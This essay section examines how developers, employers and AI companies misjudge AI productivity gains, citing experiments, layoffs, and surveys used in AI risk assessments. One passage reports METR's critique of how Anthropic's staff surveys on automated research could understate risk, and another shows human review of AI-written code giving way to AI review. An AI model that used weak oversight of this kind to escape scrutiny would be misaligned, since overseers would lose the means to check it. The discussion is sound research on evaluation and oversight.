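In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) propose that people compare a machine's perceived reliability with their own. People who overestimate the machine's advantage rely on it too much ("misuse"), while those who underestimate it rely on it too little ("disuse"). The developer with ten tasks decides in the same way, but compares how long the work would take with and without AI.

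In one experiment that supports this rule, people ran a simulated orange juice plant and could control each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to a computer. Their use of automation depended on how good they thought it was compared with themselves. They rarely changed their minds during a session, even after a subsystem had failed.

In other experiments, students tried to spot a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, with help from a computer program. How much they relied on the program depended on when they saw its answer. Students who saw it before giving their own went along with 27% of the program's wrong answers and overruled only 13% of its right ones. In another version, students answered first and later chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the program's. Even among those who had learned that the program had done far better, 81% chose their own. Using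 a coding agent is closer to the first version, because the developer often sees the AI's solution before working out their own.

People also accepted a simulated AI assistant's answers more often the more accurate they believed it to be. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. For each item, they either accepted the AI's answer or acted on their own.

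Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one kind of task to the next, even though its accuracy differed between tasks. Those whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher, on average. Within a task, they changed their estimates about half as much as the evidence warranted. If the AI's mistakes should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 70%, it would have fallen only to about 75%. A developer who has watched an agent fix a small bug in seconds might likewise expect too much of it in a large restructuring, and be slow to correct that expectation.

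#### Seconds saved on simple tasks

These experiments all concern accuracy, whereas *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs about speed in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or summarizing a short text, were much simpler than programming, and the AI was a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an older model.

On average, people predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, or about 57% of the time. When researchers randomly assigned other people to do the tasks with or without AI, those with AI were only 7.5 seconds (8%) faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Predictions for working by hand were fairly accurate (99 seconds against an actual 94), but people expected the tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, and they took 86. More than half of that time went into writing the prompt.

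Another of the experiments tested whether using AI affects later use. Participants were randomly assigned to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks by hand, or no tasks. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand. People who had started by hand didn't use AI less than those who had started with no tasks, so the difference probably arose because using AI made people more likely to use it again.

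The people who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working by hand was faster, although those who chose AI for the easy tasks took about seven seconds longer. Yu and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people overestimate it, so they use it more.

The experiment supports only part of that loop. Participants gave their opinion about speed after choosing, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made. On average, they agreed that the easy tasks were faster by hand, so a belief that AI was faster can't explain all of their use of it. Habit might explain some of the rest, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of the participants how long each method takes, then see whether that half used AI less than the others.

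### Employers who act on a believed gain

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, announced in 2025 that the company would hire no new engineers that year. He cited a 30% increase in engineering productivity, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers* (2025). In an interview reported by ITPro, he said he had kept the number of engineers mostly flat, at about 15,000, for the same reason.

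A decision to freeze hiring depends heavily on the size of the productivity gain. If 15,000 engineers become 30% more productive, the company gains the equivalent of 4,500 engineers. If the true gain is 10%, it gains the equivalent of 1,500. A company that needed 3,000 more engineers and froze hiring because it believed the 30% figure would then be 1,500 short. That figure comes from Salesforce itself, which sells AI agents and so has a commercial reason to report large gains.

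Kurtenbach (2026) reported in February that the payments company Block was laying off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had told shareholders that AI tools had changed how to build and run a company. Block's chief financial officer told Fortune (2026) that developer productivity had risen by 40% per engineer since September. Payment Expert (2026) seems to report the same figure, but describes it as an increase in the amount of production code shipped per engineer.

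Block therefore relied on a count of code as well as its developers' beliefs. But the amount of code can rise much faster than the amount of finished work, as Chen and Stratton found at other firms. Even if 40% more code meant 40% more useful work, 71 engineers could do what 100 did before, which would justify cutting 29% of engineers. Block cut roughly 40% of its whole staff, presumably including many people who don't write code, so it must have expected further gains or had other reasons.

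It probably had both. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged. Executives may also prefer to attribute layoffs to AI because investors like to hear about it. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading after the announcement. The two cases show that executives cite the gains they believe AI brings as a reason for limiting staff, but they don't show that better figures would have changed those decisions.

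#### Surveys of executives

*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a survey suggesting that other companies have also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do soon. Angelo (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. About 80% reported cutting staff, but the cuts did not correlate with a higher return on investment. This result can't show whether the companies had misjudged AI, since a company may cut jobs because it is already doing badly.

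For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers. On average, the executives said AI had raised their firms' labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied much smaller gains, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in most other industries. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives were seeing were more of a wish than a realized fact.

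This is a different kind of evidence from the similar-looking perception gap in METR's trial, because both figures here depend on what the executives themselves attributed to AI. Their answers are inconsistent with each other, but there is no outside measurement to show which is wrong. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mainly reflects a delay, because a firm that works better may take a while to earn more.

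So far, few employers seem to be making large cuts because of AI. The same executives expected AI to lower total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large companies and slight growth at small ones. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 9% of the chief executives of large US companies planned to cut jobs that year because of AI, while 55% expected to hire more because of it.

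#### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of another company, a mid-sized software firm, asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, and much of that gain followed. The company paid for AI tools without a limit per person and measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026.

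By then, active developers were producing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of this increase would probably have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was 1.46×. The typical pull request became larger, so developers hadn't simply split up their work to reach the target. They worked slightly more days, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

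The gain came with a rise in spending on Claude Code, from $42 to $856 per developer per month in the nine months to April, and with twice as many pull requests for reviewers to handle. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of expected and realized gains, argues that productivity gains are not net gains if they add to the time people spend on oversight, including review and repairs.

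The company handled the extra load mainly by giving review to AI as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more pull requests than before because the total roughly tripled. But the number without human review also grew, from 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 to about 99 of every 310 by April 2026, when the company had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had earlier.

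AI raised output, people couldn't keep up with the reviews, and the company let AI do more of them. This handover didn't require anyone to misjudge anything. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring.

### Staff estimates in AI companies' risk assessments

AI companies also use beliefs about speed to judge how dangerous their models are. If AI could do most AI research, models might improve faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic has therefore surveyed its staff about new models and published results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos Preview was a poll of 130 people on Slack.

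Anthropic relied on staff opinion partly because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of its automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes the staff's productivity estimates from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The estimated gains from using AI ranged from 30% to 700% (1.3× to 8× as productive), with a median of 100% (2×).

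Anthropic's most important survey question was about replacing researchers rather than speeding them up. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes how Anthropic asked this. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand.

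Five of the 16 respondents first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the alarming answers can make a survey's results look more reassuring than they should. The wording of a survey can do the same, and this survey told staff that it was a main input for ruling the risk in or out.

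METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research.

#### Errors in both directions

Suppose a company plans to introduce stricter safeguards once AI doubles its researchers' productivity. If staff report a 2.1× speedup when the true figure is 1.4×, the company will introduce the safeguards too early. That is safer than introducing them too late, but managers who believe the 2.1× figure may leave more of the research to AI, and a false alarm can make people ignore the next one. Dzindolet and colleagues describe this "cry wolf" effect in people who work with automatic warning systems.

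Developers can also underestimate the speedup, as the freelancers in the 2022 web server experiment did. If the true figure is 2.2× and staff report 1.5×, the company acts too late. METR especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might achieve with better tools.

A company could also underestimate the speedup by correcting for an error its developers no longer make. Based on METR's 2025 trial, it might divide staff estimates by about 1.5. If staff now report a 2.4× speedup and are right, the corrected figure is 1.6×, and the company wrongly concludes that it hasn't reached the threshold.

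METR recommends that surveys use neutral wording, include more respondents, and either offer a "very unlikely" option below 1% or let respondents enter any percentage. It also wants companies to state how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. In its own survey report, METR also recommends asking about the value of the work instead of its speed. Even with better questions, other evidence is needed, such as how efficiently the company trains its models over time.

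Research could speed up enormously even if AI did not replace the researchers, for example if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. An accurate answer about whether AI has replaced researchers could therefore fail to reveal the danger of such a speedup.

### When nobody knows the time without AI

People can correct a wrong belief about their performance if they find out how they did. In the experiments with the camouflaged soldier, students were less likely to reject the program's help when the researchers kept showing them how much better it had done than they had. This worked because every photograph had a right answer, but a developer who finishes a task with AI never learns how long it would have taken without it.

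Researchers can estimate how long work would have taken without AI from people who don't use it, but there are fewer and fewer such people. Many developers in METR's second experiment avoided working without AI. At the company with the 2× target, only 36 developers were still working without AI at some point after the release of Opus 4.6, which made it hard for He and colleagues to tell whether new models had added to the gain. Their estimates of the average effect of adopting AI ranged from 14% to 45%, depending on the method, even though they had detailed records of who used it and when.

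A company could keep comparing work done with and without AI by randomly choosing one task in 20 for developers to do by hand. The more time AI saves, the larger the percentage this adds to the total time. If tasks take 100 minutes by hand, it adds 5% when they take 50 minutes with AI and 45% when they take 10.

Developers may also stop asking whether AI would be faster than coding by hand. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists three causes of misuse and disuse, one of which is failing to notice that both an automated and a manual method are available. A developer who starts every task by opening an agent doesn't compare how long the two methods would take, so even a correct belief about speed wouldn't affect which one they use.

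The mistaken belief that AI is faster can become true if developers lose practice at coding by hand. Suppose a task takes a developer 100 minutes by hand and 110 with AI, but the developer thinks AI is faster and uses it for a year. If the task would then take 120 minutes by hand and still 110 with AI, AI has become the faster choice.

### Good reasons to hand work over

Misjudged speedups may have little to do with most of the programming work handed to AI. AI now almost certainly makes most developers faster, and a developer can be very wrong about the size of the gain and still choose correctly, because the choice depends mostly on whether AI is faster at all. Someone who expects a 100-minute task to take 10 minutes with AI is still right to use it if the task takes 40. The argument that misjudgment leads to more work being handed to AI applies more strongly to employers planning their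 staffing and AI companies watching for the speedup to cross a threshold, because they need to know how large it is.

Saving effort is also a good reason to use AI. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of 1,237 people doing simple tasks, found that AI saved no time overall but lowered the effort people felt by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. A tired developer with a dull task may reasonably use AI even if it takes a few minutes longer.

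People can also overestimate how much effort AI saves them, though less badly than they overestimate time savings. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants expected AI to lower their effort by 0.90 points, but the actual reduction was 0.62. They got about two thirds of the effort reduction they expected, but less than a seventh of the time saving.

People hand less work to a tool they distrust. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that students at first considered an automated aid reliable, but distrusted even good aids after seeing them make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when the aid didn't deserve it. In earlier experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but used the automated ones less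 than they should have.

Coding agents make many visible mistakes, so some developers probably give them too little work. But the surveys of developers show that distrust of AI's code doesn't stop people from using it. Distrust may affect which work they keep. For example, they may let AI write the code but insist on reviewing it themselves. The company with the 2× target shows that this arrangement can change when there is too much code to review.

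People who cite the 2025 slowdown as if it described today's tools underestimate AI. Suppose a developer has the better tools from the example, with which the ten tasks take between 10 and 100 minutes, but still expects the old times of 60 to 150. They give AI only four tasks and need 700 minutes for all ten, when they could have finished in 550. They lose two and a half hours, compared with the one-hour loss from overestimating the old tools.
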